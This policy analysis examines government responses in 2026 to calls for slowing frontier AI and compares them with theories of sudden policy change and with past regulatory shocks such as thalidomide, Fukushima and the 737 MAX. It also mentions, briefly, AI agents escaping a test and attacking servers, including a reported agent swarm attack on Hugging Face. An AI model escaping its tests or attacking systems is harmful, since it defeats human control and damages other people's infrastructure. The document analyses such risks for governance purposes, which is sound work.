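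The administration then settled for the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September. Basu summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, so the terms could become stricter. Amodei later noted that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It contained nothing like his speed limit, so Trump had accepted the part of Amodei's plan that did not slow companies down.

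### The Trump–Xi summit

Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in Washington less than two weeks after Trump's remarks in Ireland. Coxon had hoped for this kind of opportunity. He expected Chinese developers to reach the same conclusions as American ones, and thought it "should be easy" for the two countries to slow down together.

The White House announced two much more modest outcomes from the summit on 24 September: a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, in which the two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" here means AI, as it does in the president's order to federal agencies. Trump had also used the term at the United Nations that month. The next exchange was to take place by November, according to the text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

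US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. There, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Some observers compared the result to the Cold War "red telephone". However, the White House did not define what counts as an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

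Such a hotline could still be valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese servers, American officials could explain that it was an accident before Chinese officials mistook it for an act of war. But a state can join a hotline while developing AI as fast as it can, so China's participation is only weak evidence that it would accept limits.

The two governments' accounts of the summit are hard to compare because the published terms came from the American side. Beijing did not immediately comment on them, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" also came from the White House. Xi reportedly said that AI must develop under human control. This sounds more cautious than Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI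 could threaten humanity. But the principle commits China to nothing, since nearly every AI developer would say that its models are under human control.

American officials quickly stressed the limits of what they had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan notes that the United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) that Trump had rejected these calls by 2 October, despite the progress at the summit. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) summarises a discussion among China specialists and says that competition over technology remained unresolved.

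The Korea Times expected the November exchange to coincide with Trump's visit to Shenzhen for a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. At the end of that month, Amodei applauded the White House for the hotline it had announced in September and for encouraging further cooperation. His praise did not include any limits on AI that the exchange may have produced.

### A ban in Congress

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the strictest proposal by any lawmaker that autumn. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, abilities that the bill treats as warning signs of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development in the United States and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

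The bill's list of precursors is the part most open to attack. A ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, because developers could fail to recognize that a model is superintelligent until they have built it. But a broad list would cover products that people already use. Reason, a libertarian magazine, made that objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

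Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would be a stricter, national version of Amodei's speed limit, and it might attract lawmakers who would not vote for a general pause.

### Paris and the United Nations

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to have outsiders test AI "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

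The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and their absence is more informative than the text. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but they are American companies, and no government that can regulate them at home joined the call. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets signatories decide when testing is needed, so two governments could sign the same text and carry out quite different policies.

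Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres can call for negotiations but cannot compel any state to take part. His deadline is very ambitious, given that diplomats in Geneva spent 13 years talking about autonomous weapons. The US government, through Kratsios, had also rejected global governance two months earlier.

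### The responses on Amodei's scale

Few of these measures fit exactly on a scale for agreements between rival governments. Congress was considering a national law, the accord is a promise by companies, and Guterres does not speak for a state. The table therefore gives the nearest level for each.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause, but only in the United States; not passed |
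| 13 September | Trump's remarks in Ireland | Rejects the speed limit and full pacing; open to unspecified guardrails |
| 24 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Below the narrow ban, because it forbids nothing |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Testing before release, loosely; voluntary and domestic |
| By 2 October | Trump's rejection of work with China on AI safety | Leaves little room for any level that includes China |
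| 9 November | Paris Call | Testing before release, "where appropriate"; without the United States or China |
| 23 November | Guterres's proposed framework | At least testing, if oversight is independent; no text yet |

No government accepted a speed limit or anything stricter, which is unsurprising given how much those measures would require. It is more surprising that none took up the ban on narrow dangerous uses, which Amodei thought the most feasible. Governments may have seen little to gain from a new agreement on biological weapons when they already had a treaty, or perhaps nobody with the authority to negotiate one suggested it. The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons was closest in purpose to such a ban, but those talks started long before the September calls.

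Governments did accept testing and the exchange of information, in forms that let each decide how much to do. The absence of a treaty by December is weak evidence, because three months is a short time and the European Union needed 37 months for the AI Act. Trump's stated reasons are better evidence, because they would apply equally to a proposal he had more time to consider.

### Objections to the plan

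Some critics rejected Amodei's plan because of who would run it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained that a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the standards and decide how fast the technology should advance. He objected in particular to exempting them from antitrust law. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in keeping them from writing the rules. But governments outside the United States could make the same complaint, because they would be asked to accept limits that American companies had negotiated with Washington.

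Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that AI companies should regulate themselves. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic, so a government would want someone else to design the limits even if Amodei was sincere.

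Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said of the embedded evaluators that independent audits remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies settle on their commitments and publish them. The Paris Call and the White House Accord have the same weakness.

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, was more pessimistic about governments. She considered a slowdown possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in practice, because companies and governments in many countries would have to coordinate. She suggested instead holding AI companies responsible for the risks their technology poses and restricting the electricity and water that data centres use. A state can take both measures alone, but they would slow its own developers, so a government that fears falling behind would have the same reason to refuse them as to refuse a slowdown.

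Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes the idea of choosing how fast AI develops, or "pacing", but thinks no one knows what it means in practice, which leaves it unclear what governments would be agreeing to. Opponents can then accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver. He still expects governments to try pacing soon, once the speed of progress itself begins to frighten people.

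In November, Amodei said that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research into making future models more capable. He called this a first small step. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, harshly criticized the proposal in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 85. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from extremely dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain.

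### Did states refuse restraint, or the chip controls?

The simplest reading of these events is that governments refused a call for restraint. A more hopeful reading is that they refused only Amodei's combination of cooperating with China and preserving the American lead, and that a more even-handed offer would do better. In November, he described his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" for advanced chips.

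The proposal's chip controls do not explain the American objections to it. American officials designed the chip controls and benefit from them, so they had no reason to reject a plan because it included them. Trump objected to slowing AI down, and Kratsios objected to global governance. Removing the chip controls from the proposal would resolve neither objection, and Trump would probably like the plan even less without them.

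Trump's main reason for refusing a slowdown, that China would catch up, may be weak. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. On this view, the United States could slow down without falling behind. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. If Trump accepted these arguments, he would have one less reason to refuse, though he would still believe that the dangers are not real.

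The hopeful reading is plausible for China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) contends that Beijing will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to use the threat of throttling as leverage for a mutual deal. This conflicts with the argument that the United States can safely hold back. Parrack's nine-to-one ratio reassures Washington only while it lasts, and the chip controls help preserve it. China therefore has good reason to reject a deal that feels safe to the Americans because of that ratio.

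Nobody has tested the hopeful reading, since the reported outcomes of the summit do not include an offer to trade access to chips for a mutual limit on the pace of AI development. China's absence from the Paris Call is only slight evidence against it, because the promises in that document had nothing to do with chips and a government can stay out of a French initiative for many reasons. The United States stayed out too. Smith suggests another obstacle, that China may not be frightened enough of AI, in which case even a fair offer could fail.

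The US government refused to slow AI down, but it was already testing frontier models before release under its own framework, and it agreed to talk to China about incidents. It seems willing to accept restraints that it controls and can reverse. China has not publicly faced the same choice. It could face one by November 2027 under Guterres's framework, if the negotiators keep chip exports out of it and both governments take part.

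## Theories of why policy changes suddenly

The Trump administration favoured light regulation of AI in early 2026, yet by the summer it was testing frontier models before release. Governments that refused to slow AI down that autumn could conceivably change course as quickly. Political scientists have three main theories of why policy changes suddenly. All three grew out of research on American domestic policy, so they apply less clearly to a treaty between rival powers. They still matter for a moratorium because they cast doubt on the assumption that states would reach one by tightening their rules step by step.

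### Long stability and short bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out the theory of punctuated equilibrium in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). The name comes from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that barely change for long periods and then change a great deal in a short time.

The theory starts from the fact that a government faces thousands of problems, but its leaders can think about only a few at once. They leave the others to specialists, typically an agency, a few legislators and the industry concerned. If such a group controls an issue and outsiders accept its view, it has a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains how the breakdown of a monopoly makes large changes possible. While the monopoly lasts, the group can answer complaints with small adjustments. But if enough outsiders start to see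 the issue as a danger, other committees, agencies and courts start to deal with it too. This gives critics new places to complain, which attracts more attention and more critics.

American nuclear power is the classic case. One federal agency and one congressional committee promoted it for years as cheap and safe. Baumgartner and Jones found that this monopoly had collapsed by 1974. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) points out that this was five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for the industry's decline.

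Baumgartner and Jones also describe waves of enthusiasm, bursts of policy change in which governments rush to promote something new rather than restrict it. A government alarmed by a rival's AI could suddenly launch a crash programme instead of halting development, and we can't predict which from the theory alone.

### The test on public budgets

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) examined annual changes in spending categories, such as defence or health, in European and North American democracies. Governments make these spending decisions every year, so the study did not have to rely on hand-picked examples of sudden change.

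If governments responded in proportion to many independent pieces of news, these changes would roughly follow a bell curve, in which about 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the average, another 27% fall between one and two, and only about one in 16,000 is more than four away. Most of the actual budget changes were tiny, a few were enormous, and fewer were moderate than a bell curve would predict. The pattern held in both presidential and parliamentary systems.

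Researchers usually measure this shape with a statistic called L-kurtosis. To calculate it:

1. Pick four budget changes at random and put them in order.
2. Take the gap between the largest and the smallest, and subtract three times the gap between the middle two.
3. Average the result over all possible sets of four, and divide by four.
4. Divide that by half the average gap between two changes picked at random.

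L-kurtosis is 0 for changes spread evenly over a range, about 0.12 for a bell curve, and at most 1. For example, if 98% of budget lines stayed the same, 1% doubled and 1% fell to zero, it would be about 0.95. Ordinary kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve, raises each deviation to the fourth power, so a single extreme value, such as a wartime budget, can dominate it. L-kurtosis is much less sensitive to single values and works better with small samples.

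The 2009 article also claimed that the changes follow a power law, in which the frequency of a change falls by a constant factor each time its size doubles. A power law forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Jones and Christian Breunig, who co-wrote the article, later helped write a warning about identifying power laws this way. Poliscidata's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises their point that such graphs can suggest a power law where none exists. This weakens the article's claim to have found a general law, but budgets can still have more extreme changes than expected without following a power law.

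A bigger problem is that different causes can produce the same shape. Wars and recessions are rare and large, so even a government that responded to events in proportion might make sudden, large changes to its budget. Pooling data on stable programmes, such as pensions, with data on volatile ones, such as disaster relief, would also produce a tall peak and long tails.

Baumgartner et al. (2009) ran a better test by comparing institutions within the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Holding a hearing or asking a question in parliament takes much less agreement than passing a law or a budget. In each country, the more agreement an institution needed to act, the higher the kurtosis of its changes. We should expect this pattern if institutions hold back change until the pressure overwhelms them. It is hard to explain by shocks alone, because institutions in the same country face the same wars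 and recessions.

A treaty between the United States and China would be harder to agree on than anything in these data. Nobody has tested whether the pattern extends that far. If it does, states would do almost nothing about a moratorium for a long time and then, if they acted at all, make a large change at once. The weakness of the Paris Call would then be a poor guide to the chance of a stricter agreement later. China is harder to predict than the United States. Its leaders face fewer formal vetoes, which should make it easier to change policy, but officials may hide bad news from them until a problem is severe.

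### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon developed his theory of multiple streams from interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and published it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, meaning that people can reasonably think about the same problem in more than one way.

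Kingdon separates three processes that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as the government's responsibility, perhaps because unemployment rises or a plane crashes. In the policy stream, specialists spend years developing proposals, most of which fail because they are impractical or clash with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when all three are favourable at once, and someone must then connect the problem to a proposal before attention moves on. Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and they often have a proposal ready and wait for a problem it can solve.

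Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* applied Kingdon's theory to 63 US federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. The documents said little about dramatic events or evidence of social harm, which in Kingdon's theory can draw attention to a problem, and much more about economic and geopolitical competition. They often mentioned ethics but seldom turned it into specific policies.

ChatGPT opened a window for AI policy in late 2022. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* argues that it opened too early, before most of the truly dangerous capabilities existed. Advocates of AI safety had to propose rules for future technology, so their proposals were easy to dismiss as speculative. The EU used the window better than Britain did, and Kingdon's theory suggests this was because the EU already had a bill to amend.

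The same theory fits September 2026 fairly well. The problem was prominent and proposals were ready, but Trump would accept only those for outside evaluation.

### Why some disasters change policy

Kingdon noticed that problems often need a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience to draw attention to them, and he called all three focusing events. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to sudden events at a definite time and place. Coxon's resignation post might have been a focusing event under Kingdon's definition, but Birkland would call it a symbol.

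In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Its effect on policy depends heavily on who is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers who studied earthquakes were organised and had proposals for reducing the damage. No comparable group worked on hurricanes, and debate after them tended to focus on relief.

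Whether an accident's damage is visible also affects the policy response. Oil from the *Exxon Valdez* covered birds and beaches in a famous wilderness, and environmental groups used the images to demand new laws. The accident at Three Mile Island did no visible damage, so the nuclear industry could present it as proof that backup safety systems worked.

Birkland originally thought that a disaster made its causes clearer. By 2019 he had changed his mind, because disasters often lead people to offer more explanations. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and much else. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few measures it could easily pass. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed the Patriot Act more than a year before the official inquiry began. Conservatives had wanted many of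 the Act's provisions for years.

### Which AI events, whose proposals, whose veto?

The AI incidents of 2026 were fairly weak focusing events by Birkland's definition. The agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face was new and suggested that worse harm could follow, but it hurt nobody and left no images. Mythos was a capability that most people never saw in use. Grok's sexualised pictures had identifiable victims and an obvious culprit. However, the EU's ban on such material does not slow frontier AI, so even an effective focusing event may be irrelevant to a moratorium. Gradual harms such as job losses are not focusing events, although in Kingdon's theory statistics can also open a policy window.

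In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think binding international rules are close to impossible without a large enough AI crisis. They argue that the United States has no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights. International bodies cannot overrule either country. The crisis they have in mind could be cascading failures of AI systems that freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response, or a malfunction that shows people had much less control over AI than they believed.

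In their account, four things decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

- whether people understand it as a shared danger instead of an isolated failure;
- whether someone has the recognised authority to act quickly;
- whether institutions for coordination already exist;
- whether the main players' incentives line up.

Wilkinson and colleagues take these factors from three past crises, in finance, cybersecurity and public health. Three cases can suggest which factors matter but can't show how much each contributes. In line with Kingdon's logic, they advise governments to draft treaty texts and agree on "red lines" before a crisis, because there won't be time afterwards. They also advise governments to give their AI safety institutes powers to respond to emergencies, and to build tools for shutting models down.

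Proposals for testing and incident reporting are much further along than proposals for a halt. California already has a reporting law, and US senators have drafted legislation that would create a power to block models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act offers a text for a national pause, but a policy window in late 2026 would probably have led to more testing, because officials could have adopted testing rules with little further work. Supporters of a moratorium could improve their chances by having a treaty text and a verification method ready.

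The American export controls of June 2026 show a risk of this strategy, because officials responded to a safety scare by using a power designed to keep technology away from foreigners. A government that sees AI as a contest with China is likely to treat an AI disaster as a reason to win that contest, especially if a Chinese system caused it. A crisis might weaken vetoes, as Wilkinson and colleagues expect, but it could strengthen them if one rival blames the other for it.

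Opponents of change also have an easier task than its supporters. Birkland notes that they can slow the debate until attention fades and the drawbacks of action become clearer. A developer whose agents escaped but were stopped within a day could say, as the nuclear industry has, that the safeguards had worked. A moratorium needs the consent of both the US and Chinese governments, so delay by either might be enough to block it.

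A policy adopted in a sudden burst of change might not last. Baumgartner and Jones expect new institutions to defend a new policy, but the reporting duties Biden imposed and the controls on Anthropic's models created few institutions that could do so. Officials adopted both without Congress and could end them the same way. A treaty would be harder to adopt, but it might be harder to abandon if it came with an inspectorate and domestic laws in each country.

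### Can anyone recognise a window in advance?

Critics object that these theories can explain any outcome after the fact. Proponents can say the window was open if policy changes, and that the politics were wrong or the proposal wasn't ready if it doesn't, so no outcome could count against the theory. Birkland concedes much of this, calling his own theory "entirely retrodictive" because we can't know how much an event focused attention until we have watched its effects. He also admits that scholars tend to study fields prone to disasters, which may bias their choice of cases.

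He answers this by separating the event from its effects. Researchers can classify an event as a *potential* focusing event by its rarity and harm alone. They can then count bills, hearing witnesses and news reports over the following period, which he set at two years in his own work. He predicts that attention will rise and that the range of proposed solutions will first widen and then narrow. Any of these predictions could fail. A large disaster that attracted less attention than a similar earlier one would be especially informative.

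Punctuated equilibrium passes a stricter test, because researchers can rank institutions, before looking at the data, by how hard it is to reach a decision in them. But it predicts the overall distribution of policy changes, not when a particular change will happen. Kingdon's theory is the hardest to test, because an analyst would have to record in advance which proposals were ready, what the public thought and who could block a decision, and then predict the result.

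*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* is a first attempt to test whether AI regulation is a response to crises, as the usual theory holds. It compares media coverage of AI and nuclear energy with Google searches and a list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. New capabilities tended to bring more coverage, and more coverage tended to go with more regulation. However, two of the paper's three main findings cast doubt on the crisis theory, and it suggests that any coverage, alarming or not, might lead to rules. The causation could also run the other way, since journalists write more about AI when legislators are debating it.

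If Birkland's two years are the right period, it is too early until September 2028 to say that the alarm of September 2026 failed to change policy. A second incident before then would make the first more important, because Kingdon found that a disaster that could look like a fluke on its own looks like part of a trend when another follows soon after.

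## Cases of sudden regulation after a shock

Governments have sometimes passed strict rules within days or months of a disaster. The United States rewrote its drug law in 1962 after thalidomide deformed thousands of babies. Germany gave up nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In March 2019, aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and New Zealand moved to ban most semi-automatic guns. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, a moratorium might be closer than the record of AI regulation suggests. But equally shocking events elsewhere have barely changed policy, and in all four cases much of the response existed before the disaster.

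### Thalidomide and the US drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He wanted cheaper medicines and more government control of the industry, but his bill lacked support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of American policy on drugs for rare diseases.

The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sleeping pill, and pregnant women also took it for morning sickness. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article on an American doctor who investigated the drug, recounts that in November 1961 the physician Widukind Lenz linked mothers' use of thalidomide to babies being born with their hands attached directly to their shoulders.

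Thalidomide was not on sale in the United States at the time. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distrusted the safety data and kept asking for more. Global Health NOW points out that the agency could already refuse a drug on safety grounds. But the American company that hoped to sell thalidomide had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials, and the FDA identified 17 American babies with birth defects linked to the drug.

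Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962, hoping to revive his bill. Congress passed a heavily revised version that dropped most of the measures to reduce prices, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, about three months after the story broke. The law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could start selling a drug if the agency did not act within 60 days.

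The law was an odd response to thalidomide. The drug was unsafe rather than ineffective, and the FDA had kept it off the market with the powers it already had. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and blames it for entrenching animal tests, although thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. "Panic" seems unfair, since the bill grew out of three years of hearings. Although it fitted the accident poorly, the law has lasted for more than 60 years. Its 1938 predecessor also followed a drug disaster, according to the FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

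### Fukushima and Germany's nuclear exit

Germany decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. In 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' operating lives by an average of 12 years (Wilhelm and Grittmann 2016). On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

On 16 March, the German environment ministry told the regional governments that the country's seven oldest reactors had to come off the grid for at least three months. According to Energy Transition's *EnBW* (2016), the ministry applied section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that the plants' age and the events in Japan raised a suspicion of danger. An eighth reactor was already offline. World Nuclear News, the industry's news service, complained in *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016) that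 the government had sought no independent advice on whether the plants were safe. Merkel had political reasons to hurry, since her party faced an important regional election on 27 March, which it lost to a coalition led by the Greens.

The exit law followed on 31 July, less than five months after the accident. It permanently closed the eight oldest reactors and required the other nine to shut down by the end of 2022, according to the law blog Sustainable Energy Law (2016).

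The energy company RWE sued over the initial shutdown, which DW reported could cost it up to €1 million a day in revenue. A court in Hesse found that the regional government had illegally closed RWE's two reactors at Biblis. Germany's highest administrative court upheld the finding in January 2014, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*. By then the exit law had permanently closed both reactors, so RWE could hope only for compensation.

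The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the exit law in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) but found that parts of it violated the companies' property rights. Clean Energy Wire reported that newspapers put the companies' claims at about €19 billion. The court explained in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that Parliament's first attempt to fix the violation had never taken effect. The government settled in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

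Most other countries with nuclear power kept their reactors after the Fukushima accident. France, which got about three quarters of its electricity from 58 of them, ordered safety upgrades. American regulators required extra backup equipment, and Britain confirmed its plans to build new plants. China suspended approvals of new reactors within a week of the accident and resumed them after 19 months. These governments were responding to the same accident as Germany, but Germany differed in having a large anti-nuclear movement, an exit plan that it had weakened only months earlier, and reactors that supplied less than a quarter of its electricity.

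### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a new 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by telling pilots how to handle a fault in the flight controls, and the aircraft stayed in service. On 10 March 2019, another one crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. Most of the world's aviation authorities then acted within four days:

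- **11 March:** China ordered its airlines to stop flying the type by 6 p.m., which grounded 96 aircraft, about a quarter of those delivered. Indonesia followed nine hours later. The FAA declared the aircraft airworthy and said that it had no evidence to justify action.
- **12 March:** Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, India and Turkey suspended flights. So did the European Union's aviation agency, which called its decision precautionary. It cited similarities between the two crashes and admitted that it had no direct access to the investigation.
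- **13 March:** Canada grounded the aircraft after receiving new information, although its transport minister had said the day before that he would gladly board one. President Trump announced the American grounding the same day. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand also acted.
- **14 March:** Japan and Russia joined them.

By 18 March, all 387 aircraft were grounded. No country needed a new law, because aviation authorities can suspend an aircraft type or close their airspace to it by order. Boeing's chief executive had called Trump to assure him the plane was safe, but this did not prevent the grounding. It cost the company about $20 billion directly.

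The FAA was among the last major authorities to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. It had certified the plane and let Boeing do part of the certification work, so grounding it meant admitting that the agency's judgement might have been wrong. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software that contributed to both crashes. Congress tightened the certification rules in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash.

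The FAA seems to have become more cautious since then. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the agency grounded the affected aircraft the next day, although nobody had died.

### Christchurch and Sandy Hook

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Within 72 hours, the cabinet had agreed to change the gun laws. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a ban on military-style semi-automatic weapons on 21 March (New Zealand Government, *NZ bans military style semi-automatics and assault rifles*, 2019). That afternoon, to prevent stockpiling before the ban took effect, the government used an order under section 74A(c) of the Arms Act to reclassify many of these guns so that people with an ordinary licence could no longer buy them.

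The bill reached parliament on 1 April. A committee received more than 13,000 submissions during a shortened consultation, according to the Firearms Safety Authority's *2019 firearms law changes*. Menon (2019) reported for Reuters in *New Zealand's parliament has voted 119-1 to change its gun laws* that lawmakers passed the bill by 119 votes to 1. It became law on 12 April, 28 days after the attack.

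Most of the measures had been proposed more than 20 years earlier. After a shooting at Aramoana killed 13 people in 1990, parliament considered banning these guns but rejected the idea, partly because it would have had to compensate their owners. In 1997, a review by the retired judge Thomas Thorp recommended a ban, a buy-back and limits on magazine size. A 1999 bill to register firearms stalled after intensive lobbying by gun groups, and the government dropped it in 2004 (Swinton, 2019, *A Turning Point for Firearms Regulation*).

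*The extent to which evaluation is called for*, by the Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack, gives two reasons for the inaction. Politicians took gun owners' objections seriously because there were so many of them, and the licensing system seemed to work reasonably well. Government assessments in 2011 and 2014 had warned that a terrorist could obtain semi-automatic weapons legally, but the warnings were evidently not enough to prompt action.

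The ban has outlasted the government that passed it. Nicole McKee, the minister responsible for firearms in the next government, complained in the New Zealand Government's *Licenced firearm owners heard with improvements to Arms Bill* (2026) that her predecessors had "rushed through changes with next to no consultation". A new Arms Act replaced the old one, and most of it took effect on 23 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand's new firearms laws take effect* (2026). But RNZ's *Effective ban on semi-automatic firearms survives reform* (2025) reports that the rewrite did not reopen the market for military-style guns. The new Act also moved firearms regulation from the police to an independent agency of the kind Thorp had proposed 29 years earlier (Ministry of Justice, *Parliament passes new firearms laws*, 2026).

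A comparable shock in the United States had produced no federal gun law. On 14 December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Swinton was then a government lawyer helping Vice President Biden's office draft a response. In April 2013, a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. A ban on assault weapons got only 40. Congress had an obvious model in its earlier ban. *Public Mass Shootings*, a study of that ban's effects, notes that Congress passed it in 1994 and let it expire ten years later.

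New York State passed a stricter gun law 32 days after Sandy Hook, nearly as quickly as New Zealand did after Christchurch. The shock was therefore strong enough to change the law where supporters of gun control held enough power. In Congress, they needed votes from senators whose constituents opposed gun control. *Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms* reports that interest in gun reform peaks in the four days after a mass shooting, while conservative gun owners vote reliably and punish politicians for even modest moves towards it. Congress did pass a modest gun law in June 2022, a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

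### Elapsed times and durability

| Shock | First official action | New law | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, linked to birth defects in November 1961 | FDA had already withheld approval | 11 months | Proof of efficacy is still required |
| Fukushima, March 2011: Germany | 5 days: order for a three-month shutdown | Under 5 months | All reactors closed by April 2023 |
| Fukushima: France | Safety review and upgrades | No exit law | Upgrades; most reactors still run |
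| First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | 9 days: instructions to pilots | None before the second crash | Overtaken by the grounding |
| Second 737 MAX crash, March 2019 | 1 day in China, 3 in the United States | 21 months, on US certification | US grounding ended after 20 months; certification law remains |
| Christchurch, March 2019 | 6 days: order restricting sales | 28 days | Ban survived; other rules rewritten in 2026 |
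| Sandy Hook, December 2012: US Congress | About a month: minor executive actions | Main proposals failed after 4 months | No federal ban; modest law in 2022 |

The German shutdown and the New Zealand order were stopgaps that each country's parliament replaced with permanent laws. The grounding was meant to be temporary and ended once regulators were satisfied with the repair. A measure that takes effect in days can therefore matter without lasting, but it needs either a law to follow it or a clear condition for ending it.

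### What the successful cases had in common

Five features might explain why some shocks led to strict rules. "Existing power" in the table means officials could act without a new law.

| Case | Clear cause | Visible victims | Ready proposal | Existing power | Cost to a powerful industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Yes | Yes, mostly abroad | Yes, though for other purposes | Partial | High, but without the price controls |
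| Germany | Yes, but the tsunami risk was Japanese | Evacuees; few radiation deaths | Yes, the 2002 exit | Doubtful | High |
| 737 MAX, second crash | Only suspected | Yes | Yes, a standard procedure | Yes | High |
| New Zealand | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1997 | Partial | Low, with compensation for owners |
| France | As in Germany | As in Germany | No government plan | Yes | Very high |
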